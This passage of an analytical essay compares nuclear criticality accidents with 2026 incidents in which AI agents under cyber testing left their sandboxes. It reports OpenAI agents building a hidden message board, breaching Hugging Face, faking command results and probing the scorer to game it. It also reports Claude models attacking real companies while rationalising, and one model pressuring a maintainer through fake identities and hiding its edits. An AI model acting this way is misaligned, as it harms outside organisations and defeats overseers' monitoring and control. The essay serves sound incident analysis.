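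Ignorance explains more of the accident. Two of the three workers had never run this process, and the plant had not used it for about three years. At their trial, JCO officials testified that nobody there knew about criticality and that staff had thought a solution was safer than powder, when the opposite is true. The defendants had a reason to plead ignorance, but their testimony is consistent with the plant's license, which assumed that a criticality accident was impossible, and with the lack of a criticality alarm in the building. In 2003, the court fined JCO one million yen and gave six of its officials suspended prison sentences.

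### Wood River Junction, 1964

Practice at Tokaimura drifted from procedure over 13 years, but at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, an unapproved practice led to a fatal accident within eight days. The plant there, which opened in March 1964 to recover highly enriched uranium from scrap, cleaned its uranium solution with the solvent trichloroethane. The designers expected each batch of solvent to last at least six months, but it lasted about a week. Staff then had to wash traces of uranium out of it, which they did by shaking it with sodium carbonate solution in 11-liter bottles only 5 inches wide.

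On 16 July, with a large backlog of solvent, a supervisor let an operator do the washing in a mixing vessel 18 inches wide, provided the uranium content did not exceed 800 parts per million. An operator on another shift learned the method too. Over the next eight days, the two operators washed between 20 and 24 bottles this way without trouble, although the plant's license covered neither method.

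The vessel was safe only with very dilute material. On 23 July, staff cleared a blockage of uranium crystals from a pipe, dissolved the crystals and stored the liquid in correctly labelled bottles of the same type as those used for solvent. The liquid was more than 200 times as concentrated as the solvent that the supervisor had allowed in the vessel. The next evening, an operator asked whether he should wash some solvent, and his supervisor said it was unnecessary. The operator went ahead anyway, took a bottle of the concentrated solution by mistake and emptied it into the vessel. He received about 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later.

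About an hour and a half after the accident, the plant superintendent went in with the shift supervisor to drain the vessel and switched off its stirrer. The swirling liquid settled into a more compact shape, which probably caused a second burst. The superintendent received about 60 rad and the supervisor about 100. Neither man noticed the burst, and investigators discovered it only because the doses were too high for what the men had reported doing.

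Taking the wrong bottle was a plain mistake, but the new practice made it fatal. Under the old method, the concentrated solution would probably have stayed in a narrow bottle, which could hold it safely.

### Why harmless departures gave false assurance

Workers at both plants had seen their new practice succeed, but they could not tell from this how much margin was left. Without neutron instruments, a vessel with k at 0.6 looks the same as one with k at 0.98. At Tokaimura, the workers put six batches, six times the limit, into the tank with no reported sign of trouble. Each pour would have seemed to confirm that the tank was safe, even as it brought the solution closer to criticality. Experimenters avoid this mistake by measuring neutron multiplication as they add material. JCO had no neutron detectors at hand, and specialists had to bring some from nearby facilities after the accident.

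A safe record also applies only to the conditions it covers. Years of mixing in cans and columns did not show that mixing in a wide tank was safe. The Wood River Junction operators had washed only bottles of weak solvent, so those washes could not show what would happen with a strong solution. Even under constant conditions, a short record is weak evidence of safety. If each wash had carried a 3 percent chance of someone picking up the wrong bottle, 24 washes in a row would still have gone well about half the time.

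Backup protection makes the loss of margin harder to see. Nuclear designers follow the double contingency principle, which requires at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes before a criticality accident is possible. At Wood River Junction, the liquid was safe as long as it was either weak or kept in narrow bottles. When staff stopped using the narrow bottles, nothing happened because the solvent was still weak, but a single mistake, putting strong liquid in a wide vessel, could now cause a fatal accident.

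Controls can also decay without anyone deciding to work differently. At a fuel reprocessing plant in Idaho in 1978, a leaking valve slowly diluted a chemical that kept uranium from building up in a processing column. The procedure required staff to sample the chemical, which would probably have exposed the problem, but the copy on the plant floor was out of date and omitted that step. A density alarm was broken, and a chart recorder had run out of paper weeks earlier. The column normally held less than a kilogram of uranium but held about 10 kilograms when it went critical. Nobody received a significant dose because the equipment was behind shielding.

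### Improvised acts at Mayak and in Buenos Aires

After a fatal accident in April 1957, Mayak set up a small laboratory to measure the conditions under which its vessels would become critical. A dedicated team of four ran the experiments from behind a thick tank of water. On 2 January 1958, they finished their first measurement with a new, larger vessel. The written procedure then required them to drain the uranium solution through a line into 6-liter bottles until the vessel was empty.

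After filling some of the bottles, they judged that the remaining solution was far below criticality and decided to pour it out by hand. Three of them unbolted the vessel and lifted it. They were right that the solution was far below criticality while the vessel stood in place, where about 58 liters formed a layer roughly 13 centimeters deep and 75 centimeters across. But when they moved the vessel, the liquid shifted into a more compact shape, and their bodies reflected neutrons back into it. The solution went past prompt criticality and hit the ceiling, about 5 meters up.

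The three who lifted the vessel received about 6,000 rad each and died within six days. Their colleague, 2.5 meters away, received about 600 rad and lost her sight some years later. Unbolting and lifting the vessel was almost certainly improvised, since the laboratory had been running for only two months and had never used this vessel. The procedure did not provide for unbolting a vessel with solution in it, but the design of the stand made it easy.

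The NRC argues that JCO's workers would probably not have taken their shortcuts if they had understood criticality. But the Mayak team took a shortcut even though measuring criticality was their job. McLaughlin and colleagues list one gap in the team's knowledge, which was how strongly a shallow layer of solution responds to a change of shape. General training would not necessarily have taught them this, but following the tedious procedure would have protected them even without that knowledge.

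Staff at Mayak improvised again on 10 December 1968, initially to get back within the rules. A sample indicated that a large tank of dilute waste held about 480 grams of plutonium, 80 more than its limit. Staff also found a layer of organic solvent floating on the waste. After changes to the piping, solvent from a nearby research project could reach this tank, and the equipment downstream could not process it.

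The shift supervisor decided to remove the solvent before the results of further samples came back. On his instructions, two operators used hoses and a vacuum line to draw it into a 20-liter glass bottle, which they then emptied into a 60-liter vessel. The regulations strictly prohibited both the makeshift equipment and a vessel of that shape. The solvent was dark brown, a sign that it was rich in plutonium, and it contained about 90 times as much plutonium per liter as the first sample.

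One of the operators saw a flash and felt a pulse of heat as he emptied the bottle for the second time. He received about 700 rem and lost both legs and a hand. The estimates by McLaughlin and colleagues imply that the two operators had transferred about 1.6 kilograms of plutonium to correct an excess of 80 grams.

The alarm sounded and everyone evacuated to an underground tunnel. A weaker burst followed more than an hour later, with nobody nearby. The shift supervisor then insisted on going back. The radiation control supervisor resisted but eventually went with him. When radiation levels rose, he forbade the shift supervisor to go farther. The shift supervisor tricked him into leaving and entered the room alone.

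Nobody saw what he did there, but solution on the floor suggests that he tried to move the vessel or pour its contents down a drain. He set off a third burst, about three times as large as the first, received about 2,450 rem and died a month later. McLaughlin and colleagues blame at least one fatal accident on a supervisor who was too anxious to bring a process back within its limits before management found out. They do not name the accident, but this one fits their description.

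On 23 September 1983, a technician with 14 years' experience was alone in the reactor room of the RA-2 research reactor in Buenos Aires, rearranging the fuel. The procedure required staff to drain the water from the vessel first, because water makes fission more likely. The technician had left the water in, and had put two fuel elements just outside the reflector instead of removing them from the vessel. The reactor apparently went critical as the technician inserted the second of two control elements that lacked their neutron-absorbing cadmium plates. The technician received about 3,700 rad and died two days later. Two people in the control room received about 35 rad each.

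Leaving the water in was drift if staff had often done it to save time, and improvisation if the technician did it only that day. Several departures at once by such an experienced person make habit plausible, but McLaughlin and colleagues give no history of earlier fuel changes that would show which it was.

### The Los Alamos review's lessons from process accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues looked for patterns in the 22 process accidents, which include Tokaimura, Wood River Junction and both of these Mayak accidents but not RA-2. They found that every accident had more than one cause. Human action was the dominant cause each time, and supervisors, senior managers or regulators always shared the responsibility. Equipment failure played a minor part or none. Many of the accidents happened during non-routine work, though 22 accidents are too few to support a strong conclusion.

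None of the 22 process accidents resulted from a faulty calculation by a criticality specialist, whereas wrong figures contributed to several of the accidents in experiments. This may be because process accidents usually happened when workers did something that no specialist had analyzed. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the causes is subjective, since investigators seldom recorded what the operators had been thinking.

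The first operational lesson from these accidents is that plants should put important instructions and any changes to procedure in writing. Operators should understand the reasons for a procedure as well as its steps, recognize abnormal conditions, and have the authority to stop work. After an evacuation, they should take no unapproved action, except perhaps to save a life.

The review also advises plants to avoid wide vessels wherever concentrated solutions could be present. This protects people even when they depart from procedure, as long as no unsafe vessel is within reach. By 1968, Russian plants had replaced more than 95 percent of their process vessels with ones of a safer shape, but that December the Mayak supervisor used an unsafe 60-liter vessel that was still available.

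The main lesson for managers and regulators is to watch the work in person. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that supervisors ask themselves when they last saw a job done properly, and that regulators ask the same question. No regulator visited the Wood River Junction plant in the 131 days between its opening and the accident. At a plant in Novosibirsk that had an accident in 1997, the regulator did not know that the criticality limits had been changed 13 years earlier.

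Managers should also make equipment easy to use and encourage staff to report their own errors without fear of punishment. Easier equipment might have prevented the Tokaimura accident. If the Mayak supervisor had felt able to report 80 grams of excess plutonium, he might have waited for advice.

It is hard to tell which of these measures matters most, because plants were hiring criticality specialists, replacing vessels and adopting written standards at about the same time as accidents became rarer in the 1960s. ANS also credits better hazard assessment and a questioning attitude among staff.

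Accidents can also happen when people follow procedure. In the April 1957 accident at Mayak, the operator followed the available procedures and broke no criticality rule. Two months earlier, with management's approval, the plant had replaced the mechanical cleaning of its vessels with a simple acid rinse. Nobody tracked how much uranium the rinse left behind, and a crust of it built up inside one vessel. That vessel held about 3 kilograms of uranium-235 when it went critical, although the limit for a batch was 800 grams of uranium. The operator died 12 days later.

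## The OpenAI tests that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The accident built up over about ten weeks. OpenAI staff noticed parts of it in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but each time agents kept working or soon resumed.

OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of events on 26 August. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigation concentrates on what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI is the main source for what its own staff knew and decided.

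### The shared software service

The test behind the intrusion was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access and intended them to work alone.

The agents needed software packages, so their sandboxes could connect to an internal service that downloaded packages from the internet. The service was therefore a point of contact between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, and a possible route to the internet.

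### First signs in May

The trouble began during training, before the hacking tests. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not open without internet access. The agent tried and failed to get online through the package service, but it left a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing database file. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, using the service as a message board. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared login that let them write files.

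On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what it did next. The team could have asked for a pause in training or for someone to close the route. Almost six weeks later, the leaders handling a related incident still did not know about the board, so the team's observation had apparently not reached them.

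### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service to post messages to each other and to get into the rest of the network. On-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

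This was probably the clearest chance to prevent the accident, since the responders knew which test was responsible and stopping it would have meant losing little more than an unfinished run. OpenAI does not explain the advice. Staff may have found it hard to recognize a real intrusion during a test in which agents were supposed to hack. They also seem to have missed the administrator access, which OpenAI lists only among the discoveries of 5 July. But they already knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, and the test required neither.

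### The outage and the restart

Agents kept using the service until their traffic crashed it late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and this time found an unauthorized administrator account and software that the agents had installed. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given them administrator access. A rebuilt copy of the service came online on 6 July.

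The repair was only partial because the sandboxes could still reach the service and the service could still reach the internet. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. The leaders in charge did not know about the board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had found it again on 27 June.

Those leaders treated the problem as a break-in and fixed the entry point they had found. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the later intrusion mainly as a security issue. It concluded only afterwards that the models had turned to forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks.

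OpenAI approved a restart of the hacking tests on 7 July, before it knew everything the agents had been doing. It could have kept the tests off until it knew, or it could have cut the sandboxes off from the service, as it did on 20 July after learning of the intrusion.

On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which was some evidence that the repair had worked. OpenAI does not say whether anyone relied on this evidence, but three failed attempts were too few to show much, like the run of harmless washes at Wood River Junction. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

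The rebuild also could not undo what the agents had learned. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the later intrusion. OpenAI had trained it while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. The company thinks this training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made a second board more likely.

### The intrusion

OpenAI detected none of the following events at the time. Wijk and colleagues report the start of the runs, and OpenAI reports the other events. All times are in UTC.

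| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The earliest restarted runs that the outside investigators reviewed begin |
| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent reaches the public internet through the rebuilt service |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board |
| 9 July | Agents take over a practice hacking environment that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them on the board |
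| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure |
| 13 July | Agents reach more of Hugging Face's source code before the company shuts them out |

The repair had kept agents off the internet for less than two days, and they got back on about three hours after the first of these runs began. They eventually ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). The agents could keep trying because a failed attempt did little to set them back, and whatever worked soon appeared on the board for others to use.

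The attack had weakened before Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but do not know what it was.

### Detection

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose agents they were. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had twice found its own agents breaking into internal systems, so it also had reason to check its own tests, but it did not connect them to the breach until 20 July.

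The alert that exposed the agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It was for unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service, where agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. The earlier attack on Hugging Face had not triggered it.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had taken full control of a machine outside their sandbox and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

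On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI had not known about the breach until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

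### Contributing causes identified by OpenAI

OpenAI found that tasks with no known solution were a major cause of the incident. Before it, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The agents rarely gave up, and those that made no progress turned to methods outside the task.

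A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be solved using the specified flaw, which is more than the share that no model had solved. Both figures could be right if models passed some tasks in other ways, since OpenAI's scorer did not check which flaw an agent used.

OpenAI could have identified the 198 tasks from its own results before the restart. Removing all of them would have had a drawback, because tasks that earlier models failed are the best ones for measuring a stronger model's improvement. Letting agents report a task as broken without penalty would have had a smaller drawback.

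To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the board.

OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, as capability testers often do. But it also left out the standing instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that including these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold. It has not shown whether they would lower the scores on legitimate attempts.

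Monitoring would have interfered less, because a monitor that only alerts staff would not have stopped an agent from solving its task. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious behavior, but it did not run them on these tests.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitor would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. This is limited evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this one, and the next may look different. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI has since tightened its isolation of high-risk tests and told responders to pause a run if they cannot quickly rule out a serious problem.

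At least two employees reportedly warned executives before the incident that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes this account from a New York Times report based partly on emails that its journalists saw. Release pressure does not fully explain the July runs, since the model that drove the intrusion was never due for release, but the employees had correctly identified the missing safeguard.

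In its two accounts of 26 August, OpenAI also faults its own handling of the warnings. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter summary says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is harsher, saying the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

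Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, where they analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards and its response to the incident. The investigators could not read all this material themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model. Agents running that model had taken part in the intrusion, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

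They agree with OpenAI that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat and that the board let agents achieve things they could not have done alone. About 1,200 agents used the main board, and about 700 joined the attack. The internal research model accounted for roughly 95 percent of those involved. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. These agents were not typical, since agents usually found the board while looking for ways around an impossible task.

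The two accounts differ in how they present the motive. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, and its technical report still describes an attempt to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did not need the answers, because within hours of starting the main board they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task.

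But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. The investigators think most agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's shorter summary also describes the agents' efforts to get past the scorer.

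Hiding the answers more carefully would not have prevented the attack, because the agents could already produce them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent obtained its flag, so it could not distinguish cheating from skill. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

The two accounts disagree more sharply about the records. OpenAI writes that none of the agents' observed attempts to falsify their actions affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found falsified command results in about 7 percent of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs, but neither account establishes whether they do. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, apparently aimed at the automated scorer and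 not at people. Even so, the transcripts are the main evidence of what the agents did, and more skillful changes would have been harder to find.

Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned it that other methods would fail. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but most continued. OpenAI describes one agent that paused over this, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

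A few agents refused to take part. The investigators searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did. Some had written that they had no way to report what they saw, but they had not looked for one.

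## Capability tests that were connected to the internet

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw to get from their sandboxes to the internet. In other tests that came to light between late July and September 2026, the connection was already open. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran test environments that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic, Meta and Google each learned that their models had broken into real organizations from these environments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access, and some used it to target real people.

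The remedy for an internet connection depends on whether it was a mistake or a bad decision. Staff can find an unintended connection by trying to reach an outside address from the sandbox before a test begins. That check would not have helped AISI, which already knew about its connection. AISI needed to reconsider whether open access was still acceptable with the models it was testing.

Some cases fall in between. In August, EDRM (2026), an organization for legal data specialists, republished an analysis that covers a test at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers had limited the agent to a list of permitted connections, but the list was too broad.

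### The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. It halted them all that day, and by 24 July it had found three incidents involving six runs. In August it found a fourth incident, which involved a single run from January.

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag tasks in Irregular's environments. The prompts told Anthropic's model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither side had known about the connection.

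Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it made internet access available unintentionally in these cases. But it also argues that some tests need controlled access, because real attackers use the internet. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes a source who said that such evaluations are typically internet-enabled and that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular may therefore have treated an internet connection as normal in a test that Anthropic assumed was offline.

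The false statement in the prompt made the open connection more dangerous because it gave the model a reason to treat whatever it reached as part of the simulation. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might have behaved differently if it had been told in the prompt that the internet was available.

The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Irregular writes that, in the task it examined most closely, the instructions named the target and gave its addresses on the internal network. An agent that got stuck at those addresses could search elsewhere without breaking an explicit rule.

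In that task, Irregular had also given its fictional target a name that matched a real internet domain. Irregular normally checks for such matches, but this domain was not well known and the check missed it. The match would have been harmless on a sealed network, but the open connection meant that an agent looking for the fictional company could find a real one.

Irregular describes all its customers' disclosures as one underlying issue from a single test scenario. This fits the cases involving the shared name, but Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each used a different scenario. All four of Anthropic's incidents had an open internet connection, a prompt stating that there was none, and no stated scope, but only one depended on the shared name.

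### How four Claude models treated real targets

In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic published a longer assessment in September, and the table combines its findings with the July account.

| Model | Problem with the task | Harm outside the test | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable | It took control of an outside party's machine and read one person's data | It almost never considered that the machine might be unrelated to the test |
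| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model could not get the flag from the practice target | It entered a real company's systems and took user data | It recognized the company as real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | It is unclear what solution the designers intended | It published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database | It noticed some signs and explained them away |
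| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into one unrelated system | It eventually recognized a real company and stopped |

In three of the four incidents, the model went outside the test only after it had lost its target or failed to get the flag. OpenAI's agents had also turned to forbidden methods when they could not solve a task. The early version of Opus 4.6 first tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, which ended when it used up its budget.

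A working way to end the task might have prevented some of this harm. Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's run, starting shortly after the target shut down, with new instructions that let the model end a broken task without penalty. The model ended the task within four turns every time.

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that the company was real but kept attacking it. When Anthropic's researchers paused a replay and asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75 percent of the time, reasoning that it could reach the company from the exercise network and that the name matched. When they asked who had given permission, it always answered that nobody had.

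Early in its run, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet. It reasoned that publishing the software would then be a real attack and unacceptable. It then convinced itself otherwise, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them. When security companies' scanners later installed the software, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

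The internal research model spent much longer on the question and ran its own tests of whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica and that neighboring machines were targets for other contestants. It stopped only after it had broken into one of them and recognized a real company.

### Anthropic's explanation in July

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means giving a model the right aims and restraint. The company argued that Claude had mistaken a real environment for a simulation, and that the mistake was arguably reasonable. Test designers often add realistic details, so a realistic target does not prove that a model has left the simulation. But Anthropic criticized how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish its software.

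The company was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three it had examined by then, had stopped without prompting. It warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but thought they fitted a pattern of newer models behaving better.

This explanation relied heavily on the reasoning the models wrote during the runs, in which they often called the internet a simulation. Anthropic took that reasoning as a record of what the models believed. It published the explanation six days after finding the incidents, before testing whether those stated beliefs explained the models' actions.

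### The September revision

In September, Anthropic withdrew its strongest claims about what Claude had believed and named two problems with the models' behavior. The first, "biased reasoning", is interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The second, "recklessness", is persisting with a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed.

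To test the July explanation, researchers restarted models from chosen points in their recorded runs, sometimes after changing the evidence, and watched what the models did next. They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 percent of these to come from real systems, so the model could recognize the evidence. During the run, however, it had clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

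The results of a second experiment are harder to explain as an honest mistake. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software, researchers strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of replays with or without the stronger evidence. If it had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious. It reliably abandoned its original route only when the researchers stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

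Forbidding access changed Opus 4.7's behavior more than evidence that the company was real. The model took some action against the real company in about 69 percent of unaltered replays, and in about 67 percent when researchers added a registration record showing a long-established business. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to about 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions were reading without changing anything. A direct prohibition from the test's operator stopped these actions completely.

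These results partly support Anthropic's view in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Reminding Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before its next action made it stop in 90 percent of replays, but a reminder three turns earlier worked in only 40 percent. The model was already well into its plan by then, and might have obeyed more reliably if the limit had been there from the start. However, its run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and one line in the opening prompt may not have remained effective for that long.

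The replays also weakened the reassurance Anthropic had drawn from the internal research model. When researchers restarted it from the point where it had identified a real company, it stopped attacking within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts. Anthropic does not know whether the model would have the same chance of stopping in every further ten actions. Even if it did, it would still be attacking after 100 actions in about 57 percent of attempts.

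The evidence has weaknesses. Anthropic was studying its own models and relied on other AI models to classify many of the results. Each replay also began after the model had already taken steps toward its attack, which may have made it more likely to continue. Tools that try to read a model's internal state gave hints that its stated confidence was not genuine, but Anthropic treats those hints as inconclusive. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

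Even so, the September account, which is less flattering to the company, is more convincing than the July one because it is based on experiments that could have supported the original explanation but did not.

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. Many of its training tasks take place in simulated settings, which may make its models more likely to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. The company also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained to accept that some tasks cannot be done. It released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now considers that release a mistake.

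Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor a model. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when researchers removed the model's explanations, but only about 1 percent when it could read them.

### The Meta and Google cases

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems during a test. In a statement to CNN, a spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that let the model reach the internet (quoted in Willison 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Information reported that the model also changed the other company's internal systems (summarized by Reuters in *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and promised a full retrospective.

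Google's case happened in May, but the company confirmed it only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google's Gemini model was looking for information held by a fictional company that shared a name with a real one. The model entered the systems of three real companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with login details it found in public. Sabin reports that it stopped each time after identifying the company as real.

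Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google called this a case of mistaken identity, not misalignment, and that its security chief, Heather Adkins, said the model had acted appropriately. That is a fair description of Gemini's decision to stop, but it had already broken in by then. Anthropic's first view of its internal research model was similarly favorable, until replays showed that the model usually continued instead of stopping. Gemini's three stops are better evidence than that model's one, but replays would show how reliably Gemini stops.

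Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the cases at Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI are mainly about managing a supplier. (OpenAI had also blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular for incidents separate from the Hugging Face breach.) A fault at one shared supplier could explain all four cases, which is a good reason not to count them as four separate failures of containment. If the four companies had lost control of their models independently, that would suggest a common problem with the models.

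The supplier's fault let both models get online, but what they did there depended at least partly on the models themselves. By the companies' accounts, Gemini stopped when it recognized real companies, while Opus 4.7 recognized one and kept going.

### The AI Security Institute's deliberate connection

AISI let its agents use the internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also ran the tests with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* calls both choices common practice in testing advanced models.

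The evaluation compared an existing practice network with a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in all. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by Mythos 5. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person responsible for approving changes, who refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases the outcome depended narrowly on human vigilance.

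Anthropic's September assessment reports no attempt at concealment in the four incidents it covers, but it does not cover the one in AISI's test. There, the model tried to disguise its activity, which the same model had not done in Irregular's test. One agent in AISI's test also left behind accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used.

In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond the intended scope. This may have encouraged the behavior but cannot fully explain it, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told agents to avoid using the open internet in this way or manipulating people. AISI writes that it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

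AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. Its other evaluations already had finer controls on network traffic, so it knew how to limit a connection. But nothing in the test itself would have prompted a new decision, because the settings were the same as for weaker models and the change in risk came from the model.

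The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. That announcement was a warning about what agents might do to outside organizations, but it described models that had escaped through a flaw, so a tester whose agents were meant to have internet access could easily have missed its relevance. Anthropic had halted its own cyber evaluations on 23 July but did not announce this until 30 July.

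On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had started three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to track the evaluation as it ran.

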